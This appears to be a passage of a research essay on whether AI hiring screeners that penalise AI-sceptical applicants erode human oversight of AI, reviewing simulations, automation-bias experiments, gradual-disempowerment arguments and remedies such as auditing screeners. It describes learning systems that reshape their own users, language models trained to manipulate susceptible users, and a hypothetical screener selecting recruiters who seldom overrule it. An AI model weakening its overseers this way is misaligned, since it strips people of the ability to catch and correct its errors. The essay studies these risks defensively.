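where *r* is the correlation between trusting AI and checking it well, and the changes are in standard deviations of the original candidates. Animal breeders use a similar calculation to predict how selecting for one trait changes another. Going from 50% to 57.1% trusting is a change of 0.14 standard deviations. If *r* is −0.2, which is only an illustration, scrutiny falls by less than 0.03 standard deviations. With Claude 3 Haiku's score it falls by about 0.09.

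Suppose sceptics catch 60% of the mistakes in an AI's output and trusting people catch 50%, so an evenly split staff catches 55% on average. Five rounds of selection using GPT-4o's score lower this to 54.3%, and outside hiring alone lowers it to 54.9%. Hiring a few people who don't understand the software would reduce the share of mistakes the insurer catches by far more.

The screener also has access only to what applicants write, not to what they believe. If a sceptical letter correlates at 0.5 with a sceptical attitude, and the attitude correlates at 0.2 with careful checking, the letter correlates with checking at only 0.1, provided it contains no other clue. Some letters do contain other clues. A description of how someone found a particular error is better evidence of skill than a general statement that people should supervise AI, so a screener that penalised both would do more damage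 than this calculation implies.

An unfair penalty on sceptics also changes the quality of those who get promoted. Sceptics who reach senior posts despite it must have been stronger in other respects than their trusting colleagues at the same level. If those strengths make them better overseers, the insurer has fewer sceptics but better ones. That recovers part of the loss, although the insurer still loses the good sceptics who just missed promotion.

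### Why similar people get chosen

Theories about managers choosing people like themselves predate AI screening, and they give some reason to expect one round of hiring to influence the next. In his 1987 attraction-selection-attrition theory, Benjamin Schneider argued that an organisation's character comes mainly from the people in it, and that as they become more alike, the organisation could become less able to adapt to changing conditions. An AI screener is involved only in the selection stage, but the people it helps to hire may attract similar applicants and make others want to leave.

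In *Men and Women of the Corporation*, her 1977 study of a large American company, Rosabeth Moss Kanter argued that managers selecting colleagues preferred people whose backgrounds made them seem predictable and easy to talk to, because managers' work was hard to measure and required a lot of trust. The same is likely to apply to selecting people who oversee AI. An insurer can count the claims an employee processes, but it rarely learns how many bad AI tools a head of risk would have let through, so those choosing her successor have to rely on impressions.

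For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at elite law firms, investment banks and consultancies, and observed a recruiting department. Evaluators looked for candidates who shared their leisure interests, experiences and style of presenting themselves, and often gave these similarities more weight than concerns about productivity. Enthusiasm for new AI tools could easily become part of such a shared culture, though Rivera did her research before these tools existed.

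Susan Athey, Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky showed in 2000 that similarity can matter even to an employer that cares only about performance. In their model, junior employees learn more from mentoring, and so become more productive, when more of the senior staff are of their own type. An employer that plans ahead therefore considers how each promotion will affect later mentoring, and may favour the majority or the minority depending on the circumstances. The organisation can have several stable outcomes, so a temporary policy can have a lasting effect. If juniors learn careful checking from seniors, an insurer that kept no careful checkers in senior posts would struggle to train new ones, even after replacing its screener.

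### Simulated careers

The best-known calculation of how small biases accumulate is a computer simulation that Richard Martell, David Lane and Cynthia Emrich published in 1996. They simulated a company with eight levels that began with equal numbers of men and women and promoted the people with the highest ratings. A bias against women that explained only 1% of the variation in ratings left them with about 35% of the top posts. On the bell-curve estimate, GPT-4o's preference between different candidates would explain about 0.25% of the variation and Claude 3 Haiku's about 3%, so the biases in the simulation were similar in size to the sceptic penalty.

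Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, repeated the simulation and found that the result depends on rather special conditions. The gap takes decades of typical promotion cycles to develop, and throughout that time the bias must remain constant and people must leave at random and at a low, steady rate. Higher turnover or a stronger link between performance and leaving reduces the cumulative effect. A difference in how widely men's and women's ratings vary can matter more than a difference in their averages.

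These conditions probably don't hold for AI screeners, because employers often replace the model behind them. A preference whose size changes with each model could still accumulate if its direction stayed the same, but not if it disappeared or reversed.

Robison-Cox and colleagues tested other explanations in companies of different sizes, the largest with seven levels and more than 27,000 managers. Even with a bias of 5%, the share of women in the upper levels remained above the researchers' target of 17%. Smaller companies tended to keep more women near the top because their employees went through fewer competitions.

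A division between line jobs, which run the main business, and support jobs was enough by itself to reduce women's share of chief executives to 25–30%. Combined with the 5% bias, it reduced their share to 5–10%, depending on company size. The division may matter for oversight because auditors and risk managers usually have support jobs. If a company chooses its leaders from the people who run its main business, few careful checkers could reach the top even if its software had no bias.

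Frequent small disadvantages can also matter more than rare large ones. In *Insidious Nonetheless*, Du, Nordell and Joseph (2021) replaced the general bias of the 1996 simulation with six specific ones. For example, women received less credit for successful projects and fewer of the "stretch" projects that can make a career. In each case, gender explained about 2% of the variation in credit. Giving women fewer stretch projects reduced their number at the top but happened too rarely to change every level. Routinely undervaluing their successful projects had a larger effect, although each instance was tiny.

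By analogy, an AI that helps write every performance review could have more influence on who reaches a company's senior positions than one that occasionally advises on a board appointment. In the same simulation, the women who reached the top had better records of success than the men there. This fits the expectation that people who advance despite a bias against them are unusually strong.

Du and colleagues also let the strength of the bias depend on both the share of women in the level above and the norms of the wider society. They did this because a simple feedback rule implies that men would face the same bias wherever women dominate, and research gives little sign of that. Feedback about AI could be lopsided too. Staff who trust AI might come to see doubters as obstructive, while sceptical staff might still welcome an enthusiast who can operate the tools.

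### Judging others by one's own strengths

Managers can keep reproducing a group without preferring it. *Self-image Bias and Lost Talent* (Siniscalchi and Veronesi, 2026) models established researchers who judge newcomers from two equally productive groups, M and F, without considering group membership. Each newcomer has a research style, and some styles are slightly more common in one group. An established researcher accepts a newcomer only if the work is sound and its style matches their own. Each accepted newcomer then replaces a random established researcher and judges later generations.

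A small example shows how this works. Suppose there are two equally good styles, A and B. In group M, 60% of newcomers use A and 40% use B, while in group F the percentages are reversed. If the established researchers start with group M's mix of styles, A keeps 60% of the posts permanently. The share of posts that goes to group M is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

and group F gets 48%. Half of the successful F researchers use style A, although only 40% of F newcomers do. If the judges considered only whether the work was sound, the groups would end up with equal shares whatever the starting point.

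The imbalance can become much larger when a style consists of many characteristics, such as field, method and way of writing. Siniscalchi and Veronesi fitted a version of the model with many characteristics to academic economics. They assumed only mild differences between men and women, and women's share settled at about 20%. Women have made up around 24% of assistant professors at the top 20 American departments since 1994, with a small rise to 28% in 2024. The similarity gives the model some support, but other causes could also keep the share flat. The requirement that styles match exactly is also extreme, although the researchers relax it in an extension.

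The psychology behind the model suggests how a company might gradually lose its sceptics even without AI. In an experiment by Amber Story and David Dunning that the paper cites, people told they had succeeded came to see a closer connection between their own qualities and what success requires. Similarly, a head of risk who built her career on fast, successful launches may sincerely believe that good risk managers launch fast. If the company hired on an objective test of how well candidates check work, which would correspond to judging only whether the work was sound, earlier managers' preferences would gradually stop mattering.

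In this model, mentoring helps more people from group F gain acceptance, but it also makes the styles that are more common in group F disappear faster, because advisers teach newcomers to work as they do. Similarly, a company that coached its sceptics to sound and act like successful managers might promote more of them but end up with less scrutiny.

### Evidence from real organisations

Evidence from real promotions supports parts of these theories but does not show that bias always accumulates. Bircan, Friebel and Stahl (2025), in *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work*, found causal evidence that male supervisors favoured male bankers and that women benefited from having female supervisors. When a new chief executive arrived, much of the promotion gap disappeared. People at the top could therefore weaken the preference fairly quickly, even after it had lasted for years.

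In *Investigating the glass ceiling*, Powell and Butterfield expected actual promotion decisions to disadvantage women, but found that being a woman helped, both directly and through job-relevant qualifications. The most important factor was whether the applicant already worked in the department that was hiring. That could be another form of choosing the familiar, or a sensible preference for people whose work the managers knew. Either way, it can preserve a department's existing habits, whatever the screener prefers.

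*Bias in Context* combined recent hiring experiments that varied candidates' gender and qualifications, and concluded that small biases in evaluations can have big consequences. This is consistent with the studies of promotion, because a small average bias can keep many people from getting a job and still leave the make-up of the senior staff almost unchanged if other influences are stronger or the bias doesn't last.

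All of this evidence concerns gender or social background, which colleagues can usually see and which rarely change. An attitude to AI is easier to hide and may change after one bad experience with a chatbot. The effect of selecting for it should therefore add up less reliably over a career, though no one seems to have tracked people's attitudes to AI through several promotions.

### Learning systems that change their own users

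In the models so far, the AI gains nothing from the kind of people it selects. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learning systems that do gain. For example, a news recommender that has to predict what its users will click can become more accurate by learning to predict them better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. The researchers call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs "auto-induced distributional shift".

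They designed simple tests of whether a learner would exploit such an opportunity. In one, the learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero. Predicting zero for both gave the best result at each step. But predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other less variable at the next step, so a learner could accept a worse result now for a better one later. Ordinary learning algorithms, which improved only their current predictions, almost never did this.

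The behaviour changed when the researchers added a second layer of training, which ran several learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. Learners that happened to make their own future easier scored well and were copied. Large groups of learners often failed the test, although no individual learner was trying to influence the future and the measure of success hadn't changed.

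In a simulated news service, the second layer made accuracy improve faster and made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Recommendations changed users in this simulation by design, so it shows only that the training method can speed up the change. Moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news service.

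*Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, gives conditions under which a model settles down when developers keep retraining it on data it has influenced. Roughly, the data must not change too much in response to the model, much as the insurer's staff settle when applicants follow them only part of the way. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users and behave normally with the rest, even when only 2% were susceptible. However, the models did not choose who the users would be.

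If a developer rewarded an AI screener for how rarely recruiters overrule it, and the screener also helped hire those recruiters, it could earn more reward by changing who they are. This can't happen with a language model that doesn't learn from the people it selects, but the vendor's business decisions can have a similar effect to training. Suppose a vendor tries two versions of its screener at different companies for three years and keeps the one with fewer complaints. If one version had filled its clients' offices with people who seldom complain about software, the vendor would keep that version and might believe it was more accurate.

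## Whether people who trust AI more check it less

A vendor's screening tool that mostly selects people who seldom complain about software weakens oversight only if those people also miss more of the software's mistakes. One simulation suggests that they miss far more, but a language model played all the people in it. Experiments with real people support the same conclusion less strongly. They also show that people who distrust an AI reject more of its correct answers.

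### Boards played by a language model

The simulation is the second half of the hiring study by Mao and colleagues. They had GPT-4o write short proposals for company boards in fields such as personnel, finance and healthcare. About half proposed handing executive decisions to autonomous AI agents, and the rest proposed ordinary changes to operations. The published percentages imply that 40 of the 77 proposals were sound and 37 flawed. The flawed ones were persuasive, but each contained one fatal error that a careful reader could find, such as a breach of regulations, inconsistent figures or unlimited permission to do something unsafe.

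GPT-4o then played five-member boards that voted on proposals. All the members of a board shared one attitude to AI, taken from the four descriptions used in the hiring test. Before each vote, GPT-4o also acted as an "AI Strategic Advisor" and wrote an analysis of the proposal, which every board received. The members rated the proposal's feasibility, risk and strategic fit and then voted, and the majority decided. Each proposal appeared twice, once labelled as written by an AI and once with a label naming a human author.

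| Attitude of all five members | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved | Flawed, giving authority to AI | Flawed, ordinary operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusting | 97.5% | 86.5% | 100% | 72.2% |
| Neutral | 100% | 77.0% | 94.7% | 58.3% |
| No mention of AI | 97.5% | 51.4% | 55.3% | 47.2% |
| Sceptical | 97.5% | 14.9% | 13.2% | 16.7% |

The sceptical boards approved as many sound proposals as the trusting boards did, so they were not just harder to please. But they were influenced by who was named as the author, approving 21.6% of the flawed proposals with a human label and 8.1% of the same proposals with an AI label. The trusting boards ignored the label. They got every vote on flawed proposals to give authority to AI wrong, yet their members were more confident in these votes than the sceptics were, at about 8.8 out of 10 compared with 6.9.

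The screeners preferred neutral candidates to sceptics. In the simulation, neutral boards let through nearly as many flawed proposals as trusting ones. If people behaved the same way, a screener that replaced sceptics with neutral candidates would do almost as much damage as one that replaced them with enthusiasts.

There are good reasons to doubt that people would. The instructions told trusting members that AI offers objectivity and speed and that they often argue for deploying it, and told sceptical members to insist on human oversight. When the first group votes to hand decisions to AI and the second votes against, GPT-4o is mostly following those instructions. The ordinary proposals, such as a new delivery schedule with an arithmetical error, are a better test because the instructions contained no opinions on them. Trusting boards still approved 72.2% of the flawed ones, while sceptical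 boards approved 16.7%. Perhaps confidence in AI makes GPT-4o's characters more lenient about everything. But trusting members may also have deferred to the AI adviser's analysis, or GPT-4o may have taken a sceptical role as a cue to find fault. Repeating the votes without the adviser would test whether deference to it explains the difference.

Real boards also contain a mixture of people, who don't all share one model's blind spots. If the simulation is accurate and a board always votes according to its majority's attitude, then boards approve 51% of flawed proposals when half of them have a trusting majority and half a sceptical one. Five rounds of selection with GPT-4o's measured preference would raise the share with a trusting majority to 63%, as the previous section calculated, and the approval rate to 60%. That nine-point increase is serious, but far smaller than the 72-point gap between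 the two extreme boards. Mao and colleagues regard the simulated members as a way to compare conditions rather than as accurate models of human behaviour.

### People who check AI output

The best evidence about people comes from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). Its 2,784 participants, recruited on a crowdworking site, each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", which the participant had to mark as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored each person on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

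A week earlier, 1,230 of these people had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. The half with less favourable attitudes caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more of the correct figures. The link between attitude and missed errors remained after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. They plotted the differences between the groups but did not report them as numbers. They could use their data to calculate the correlation between attitude and checking, which is missing from every estimate of how much harm a sceptic penalty does.

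These attitudes were not assigned at random, so the sceptics may have been thorough people who would check anything carefully. In that case, making others more sceptical would not help. This is a weakness if the aim is to train overseers, but it hardly matters for selection, because a screener that passes over sceptics would also tend to pass over careful checkers, even if scepticism isn't what makes them careful.

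Knowledge made a large difference. Participants caught 82% of the figures with spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with a technical distinction in emissions accounting, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Someone who trusts AI and knows the rules could well be a better checker than a sceptic who doesn't know them.

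The task also gave sceptics an advantage, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. Someone who rejected all seven would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted them all 43%. Few companies would buy software that makes so many mistakes. Suppose sceptics catch ten more of every hundred errors than other people do, but wrongly reject eight more of every hundred correct outputs. They would make fewer mistakes overall only if more than 44% of the AI's outputs were wrong. If 5% were wrong, hiring sceptics would be worthwhile only where a missed error did more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. An insurer might decide that this is true of refusals of cancer treatment but not of the wording of its newsletters.

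The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment in its discussion of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite signs that it is wrong. The report says the bias seems to vary in size with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. One experiment with crowdworkers is therefore weak evidence of what an insurer's head of risk would do.

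### Experts and the cost of doubt

Experience partly protects people from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because the two groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, a hospital that looked only at those results could not tell which group was more likely to notice a faulty system.

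Automation bias may also be weaker when people are doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that did not. All four of the latter tested experts on tasks that matched their expertise. Many of the nine used online workers who had little reason to be careful and were doing unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Participants in the emissions experiment also had little stake in the answers, although the chance of a bonus did not make them more accurate.

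Some experts trust AI too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players, who formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers, explanations and confidence scores, and then chose a final answer. Teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of opportunities and let an AI talk them out of a correct answer in 1.7%. When one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer, the rate of missed corrections rose to 64.5%. Strong teams were especially prone to this because they were more confident in their first answers.

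The tournament also tested something like the power to withdraw a tool. In another part of the game, the AI teammates could answer on the team's behalf and lose points for it, but the players could silence them. Eight of the nine teams gained points by doing so, and together the teams achieved 79% of the best possible gain. However, 73% of the decisions came after the ideal moment. The one team that lost points by silencing its AIs was a strong team that did it too readily. Gor and colleagues did not ask players about their attitudes to AI, so these results describe skilled players, who may or may not have been sceptical of AI.

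Distrusting AI does the most harm when the AI is better than the person checking it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns rulings that courts make against defendants who fail to respond. Unaided people did worse than the AI on every legal requirement in the review. People who worked with the AI followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and its good advice helped them more than its bad advice hurt them. A reviewer who ignored the AI on principle would have let more mistakes through.

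AI assistance can be less helpful when the AI is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two preferred answers raised people's accuracy well above the baseline on the 46 questions it had answered correctly, but brought no clear gain on the 76 it had answered incorrectly. The paper treats this as a sign of over-reliance, but the lack of a clear gain does not necessarily mean that the model's wrong answers misled people.

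What people say about their trust can also differ from what they do. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a small experiment, mostly with nurses, in which participants on average trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. Some recommendations may have been plausible or hard to check. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer AI explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

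The evidence supports a link between favourable attitudes to AI and missed errors, but it comes mainly from one large study of one task. The wider evidence is mixed. Of the 57 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, ten described over-reliance or related biases, while others found that clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust after a few errors even when the system was performing within its expected limits.

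### From one reviewer to a panel

Institutions rarely rely on one person's judgement, and how they combine judgements affects how much a change of staff matters. Suppose five people independently review a flawed proposal, and a careful reviewer has a 60% chance of spotting the flaw while a less careful one has a 30% chance. Only one of the five has to spot the flaw if a single objection stops the proposal, but three must spot it if the decision is made by majority vote.

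| Careful reviewers among the five | At least one spots the flaw | At least three spot it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Three | 96.9% | 46.2% |
| Two | 94.5% | 34.5% |
| None | 83.2% | 16.3% |

When less careful people replace two of five careful reviewers, the chance that somebody notices the flaw falls by only 2 percentage points, but the chance that a majority notices falls by 22. Replacing the last two careful reviewers lowers the chance that somebody notices by 11 points, so an institution that lets anyone stop a proposal can manage with a few careful people but should not lose them all.

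Giving each reviewer a veto also blocks good proposals. If five reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of good proposals, independently of one another, the veto rule would block 41% of them, compared with less than 1% under majority rule. A company therefore has less reason to give each sceptic a veto when the sceptics are bad at recognising good work.

Discussion can reduce this problem when a flaw is easy to demonstrate. A board member who finds a wrong total can show it to the others, who will probably change their votes, so one careful person may be enough even under majority rule. A member who thinks a risk is too high can't prove it as conclusively and may be outvoted four to one. Members of the simulated boards only submitted individual ratings and votes. Discussion could have prevented many of their mistakes, because all the flaws were visible in the text.

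The table is too optimistic in one respect, because people tend to miss the same things. In *Tool and Trainer* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants without AI help were right 77.8% of the time on average. Majorities of three were right 82.1% of the time, compared with the 87.4% expected if their errors had been independent. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) warns that AI can make errors more alike, since one misleading system can give several people the same wrong idea.

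Suppose all five reviewers read the same AI summary, which hides a quarter of flaws from everyone, and each reviewer's average success rate stays the same as before. Even five careful people with a veto can then stop at most 75% of flawed proposals, and replacing two of them lowers the share stopped by only 0.2 percentage points. The insurer would gain far more by having one reviewer read the original proposal than by hiring another sceptic.

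There seem to be no experiments on panels that mix people who trust AI with people who doubt it. The closest study, *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), gave people advice from panels of AI systems. When the systems largely agreed, people relied on them too much, but a single dissenting system reduced the pressure to conform. Wide disagreement only confused people. If a human sceptic affects her colleagues as the single dissenting system affected its users, she makes them more careful as well as spotting flaws herself, and the institution loses both benefits when she leaves.

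### Other reasons oversight could weaken

An overseer stops an error only by looking at the output, noticing the error and getting somebody to act on it. Roughly, then,

share of errors stopped = share checked × share noticed × share acted on

Staff selection mainly affects the second factor. In the previous section's example, five rounds of selection lowered that factor from 55% to 54.3%, so the institution stopped about 1% fewer errors. The other causes of weak oversight can easily do more harm.

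A heavier workload reduces the first factor. Participants in the emissions experiment spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables. At that pace, one person could check 600 in an eight-hour day. If the insurer's AI starts to make 800 decisions a day and the company hires no more reviewers, a quarter of the decisions go unchecked, and the share of errors stopped also falls by a quarter. The reviewer could work faster, but Beck and colleagues found that people who spent less time on the task missed more errors. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* notes that clinicians are responsible for checking AI-written records, and that outpatient doctors already spend nearly half of their working day on records and desk work.

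Lack of authority reduces the third factor. If managers overrule one in three justified objections, the company stops a third fewer errors, however careful its overseers are. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions will come to see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. The paper offers reasoning rather than data, but companies already face this incentive when waiting for someone's approval delays a launch.

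Deskilling affects the same factor as selection, and the evidence on it conflicts. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* reports a small set of interviews in which doctors mostly did not fear losing their autonomy. Deskilling came up as a long-term risk, but the paper does not measure it. In the cancer experiment, participants seem to have learned from AI help. Those who had it for the first 15 cases were right 87.7% of the time on the next 15 without it, ten points better than those who had never had it. But a few dozen cases can't show how ten years of working with AI would affect a radiologist's skills.

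A company that hires fewer juniors loses little scrutiny at first but may run short of experienced people later. The mammogram study gives a rough idea of the possible effect. Suppose half of a department's radiologists are very experienced and half are inexperienced, and the very experienced share falls to 40% because too few people trained in earlier years. Its accuracy on mammograms with wrong AI advice would fall by 2.6 percentage points, nearly four times the drop from five rounds of selection. Trainees may also be especially easily misled by AI while they learn. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

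Habit can also change the people whom a company has already hired. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who follows an AI's advice a fraction ε of the time. Each piece of advice can strengthen the habit, which also fades:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

η is how much the advice builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If both stay constant, ε settles at η / (η + δ) whatever its starting value. With η at 3% and δ at 1%, everyone ends up following the advice 75% of the time, and after 50 rounds only 13% of any initial difference between two people remains. A sceptic would then come to rely on the AI as much as an enthusiast hired instead, so the screener's choice would hardly matter. The difference would last only if sceptics build reliance more slowly or lose it faster. Oberman proves results about this model but does not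 test it on people.

These comparisons use partly invented numbers, but they suggest that workload and authority deserve attention before personnel. Selection could still affect all three if it influences who controls workload and authority. An operations director who is enthusiastic about AI can double the number of AI decisions without adding reviewers and overrule the objections that follow, even if every reviewer stays as careful as before.

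### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that humanity as a whole could undergo gradual disempowerment, losing influence through many small handovers. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and officials, and until recently every song and news story needed a human author. As AI takes over this work, people lose that leverage, and their formal means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, may also weaken.

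The losses can reinforce one another. For example, people who no longer earn wages have less influence over politics, and a government that depends less on their taxes has less reason to protect their incomes. Competition puts any company or country that holds back at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the result could be permanent and amount to an existential catastrophe, even if AI improves only gradually and no system ever resists human control.

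There is some evidence that people hand over personal decisions to AI. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or in which a user left value-laden decisions to the AI. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers could not determine. Users also rated these cases more favourably than average. Many of them concerned relationships and health, so they are weak evidence of how institutions make decisions.

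In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson doubts that AI would gradually disempower everyone. He argues that if AI replaces human labour, income goes to the people who own the machines, so the likely outcome is that a small group gains extreme power, which is a different bad outcome. He guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe from badly aligned AI are each about ten times as likely as all humans losing control while AI systems do what their owners want. He also expects people to notice a gradual problem and use AI to help them respond. Defenders of the disempowerment argument reply that a person nominally in charge of an institution may have little real power over it, as a modern king has little power over the taxes collected in his name, so an AI that served the institution faithfully might not serve the person in charge.

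Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity*, which is that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also push back, as people organise, strike, legislate and change their minds. The expectation of powerful AI may provoke conflict long before the technology arrives. On this view, a smooth decline is one of the less likely paths. For example, if newspapers discover that the insurer's faulty tool wrongly refused a thousand claims, the company may then want the applicant who rechecked every refusal by hand.

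Kulveit and colleagues describe AI taking over work from people. Biased screening would add a step that their argument does not need. It leaves the work with people but changes which people do it. Those people might hand the next decision to AI sooner. They might also be slower to notice trouble, which would weaken the responses that both critics rely on. Mao and colleagues propose a loop of this kind, in which trusting boards give AI more authority, but they confine it to organisations and do not present it as a route to humanity's disempowerment.

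Davidson comes closer when he tries to make the scenario he criticises as convincing as possible. In that version, people who see the danger launch fewer AI companies because they dislike the business, and those who do take part adjust their beliefs to feel better about it. The first is a selection effect and the second is persuasion, and neither requires an AI to screen anyone. An AI screener could strengthen the selection effect inside companies. It would have much less effect on outside opposition, because employers' software doesn't choose the voters, journalists and claimants who complain when an AI system fails.

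## Safeguards and law

The insurer controls how it fills its own posts, though it can't choose its critics. It can change the screener's instructions, test the screener for bias against people who check AI, or make some appointments without AI. It can also organise oversight so that less depends on who gets hired. These remedies act at different stages, and some are worse than the problem they address. Current law requires very few of them.

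### Changing the instructions

The cheapest remedy acts on the screener's preferences. Mao and colleagues first told GPT-4o to disregard enthusiasm or scepticism about AI unless it was a technical skill the job required. They also designed a scoring method, Merit-Attitude Factorization, which separates a candidate's attitude to AI from the other things a screener judges:

1. The model reads two introductions and a job title, as before.
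2. It gives each candidate marks from 0 to 10 for skills, concrete achievements, professional tone and attitude to AI. Competence with AI counts under attitude, not under skills.
3. It averages the marks for skills, achievements and tone. The mark for attitude stays on record for auditors but does not count.
4. The candidate with the higher average wins. If the averages are equal, the mark for skills decides, and then the mark for achievements.

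These are GPT-4o's signed preference scores for two versions of the same résumé:

| Instructions | Trusting over no mention | Trusting over sceptical | Neutral over sceptical | No mention over sceptical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 81.10 | 80.74 | 79.16 | 12.90 |
| Disregard attitudes to AI | 4.42 | 58.84 | 92.22 | 81.62 |
| Merit-Attitude Factorization | 13.60 | 54.24 | 78.06 | 63.08 |

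The scoring method reduced the preference for trusting over sceptical candidates by about a third, but it made sceptics lose far more often to candidates who never mention AI. This is probably because GPT-4o had given everyone who mentioned AI a lot of credit, which offset the penalty it gave sceptics for their doubts. The new method removed most of the credit but left much of the penalty. The same thing happened with Gemini 3 Flash, where the preference for trusting over sceptical candidates fell from 55.66 to 43.60 and the preference for candidates who never mention AI over sceptical ones rose from 58.30 to 80.38.

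Mao and colleagues suggest another reason, which matters more for oversight. A sentence about checking AI can express an attitude and also be evidence of skill. If an applicant writes that she found forty claims that software had wrongly refused, she reports an achievement, shows that she understands the software and reveals her doubts about it. A model that treats the whole sentence as attitude ignores the best evidence that she would make a good overseer. This hardly matters when hiring a chef, but when hiring a head of risk, the insurer should include a separate score for catching errors in automated systems, though nobody seems to have tested this.

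Another, simpler flaw in the method is that its instructions contain no rule for ties. Two versions of the same résumé ought to get equal marks for everything that counts, yet the model still has to name a winner, so it may choose based on its old preference. The insurer could avoid this by having ordinary software calculate the winner from the marks and report any tie.

Instructions can also reduce the advantage of AI-written applications. The instruction that Xu and colleagues gave screeners, to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a summary, cut self-preference by 17% to 62%, depending on the model. A vote worked better. The researchers added two small models with little self-preference to each screener and followed the majority, which cut self-preference by 60% to 71%. (The paper's introduction gives the overall range as 17% to 63%, which omits the best result.)

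Some of that improvement may come from adding noise. If the two extra voters tossed coins, they would disagree half the time and leave the decision to the original screener. The rest of the time they would agree, and the decision would be random. This would halve the screener's preference for its own writing, but also its ability to pick the better candidate. An employer should therefore check that such a panel still recognises good applicants.

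### Testing a screener for a sceptic penalty

The insurer can test its own screener much as Mao and colleagues tested models. It takes past applications for oversight posts and writes several versions of each that differ only in a sentence or two. In one version the applicant expresses trust in AI output, in another the applicant insists on checking it, and a third doesn't mention AI. The test should also include two controls that the hiring experiment lacked, a version in which the applicant insists on checking something other than AI and blind ratings of how well each version reads. The screener then evaluates all the versions using its real instructions and the real job advertisement. If it compares candidates side by side, the insurer runs each comparison in both orders.

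For an 80% chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5% significance level, the insurer needs about

pairs = 7.85 × (1 − *t*) / *s*²

where *s* is the signed preference score as a fraction and *t* is the share of pairs that end in a tie. Detecting a 5-point preference takes about 3,140 pairs if there are no ties, or 6,280 comparisons in both orders. If four pairs in five end in ties, about 630 pairs are enough. With 566 pairs and no ties, a test can reliably detect only preferences of about 12 points or more. If the screener scores applicants one at a time, the formula still works: a win is a pair in which one version reaches the shortlist and the other doesn't, and every other pair is a tie.

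Software can run thousands of comparisons quickly, whereas the insurer would need decades to find a similar lean in its own hires. But the result holds only for the model version tested, so the insurer has to repeat the test after every major update. It should also make the test applications look ordinary, because models often detect an obvious audit.

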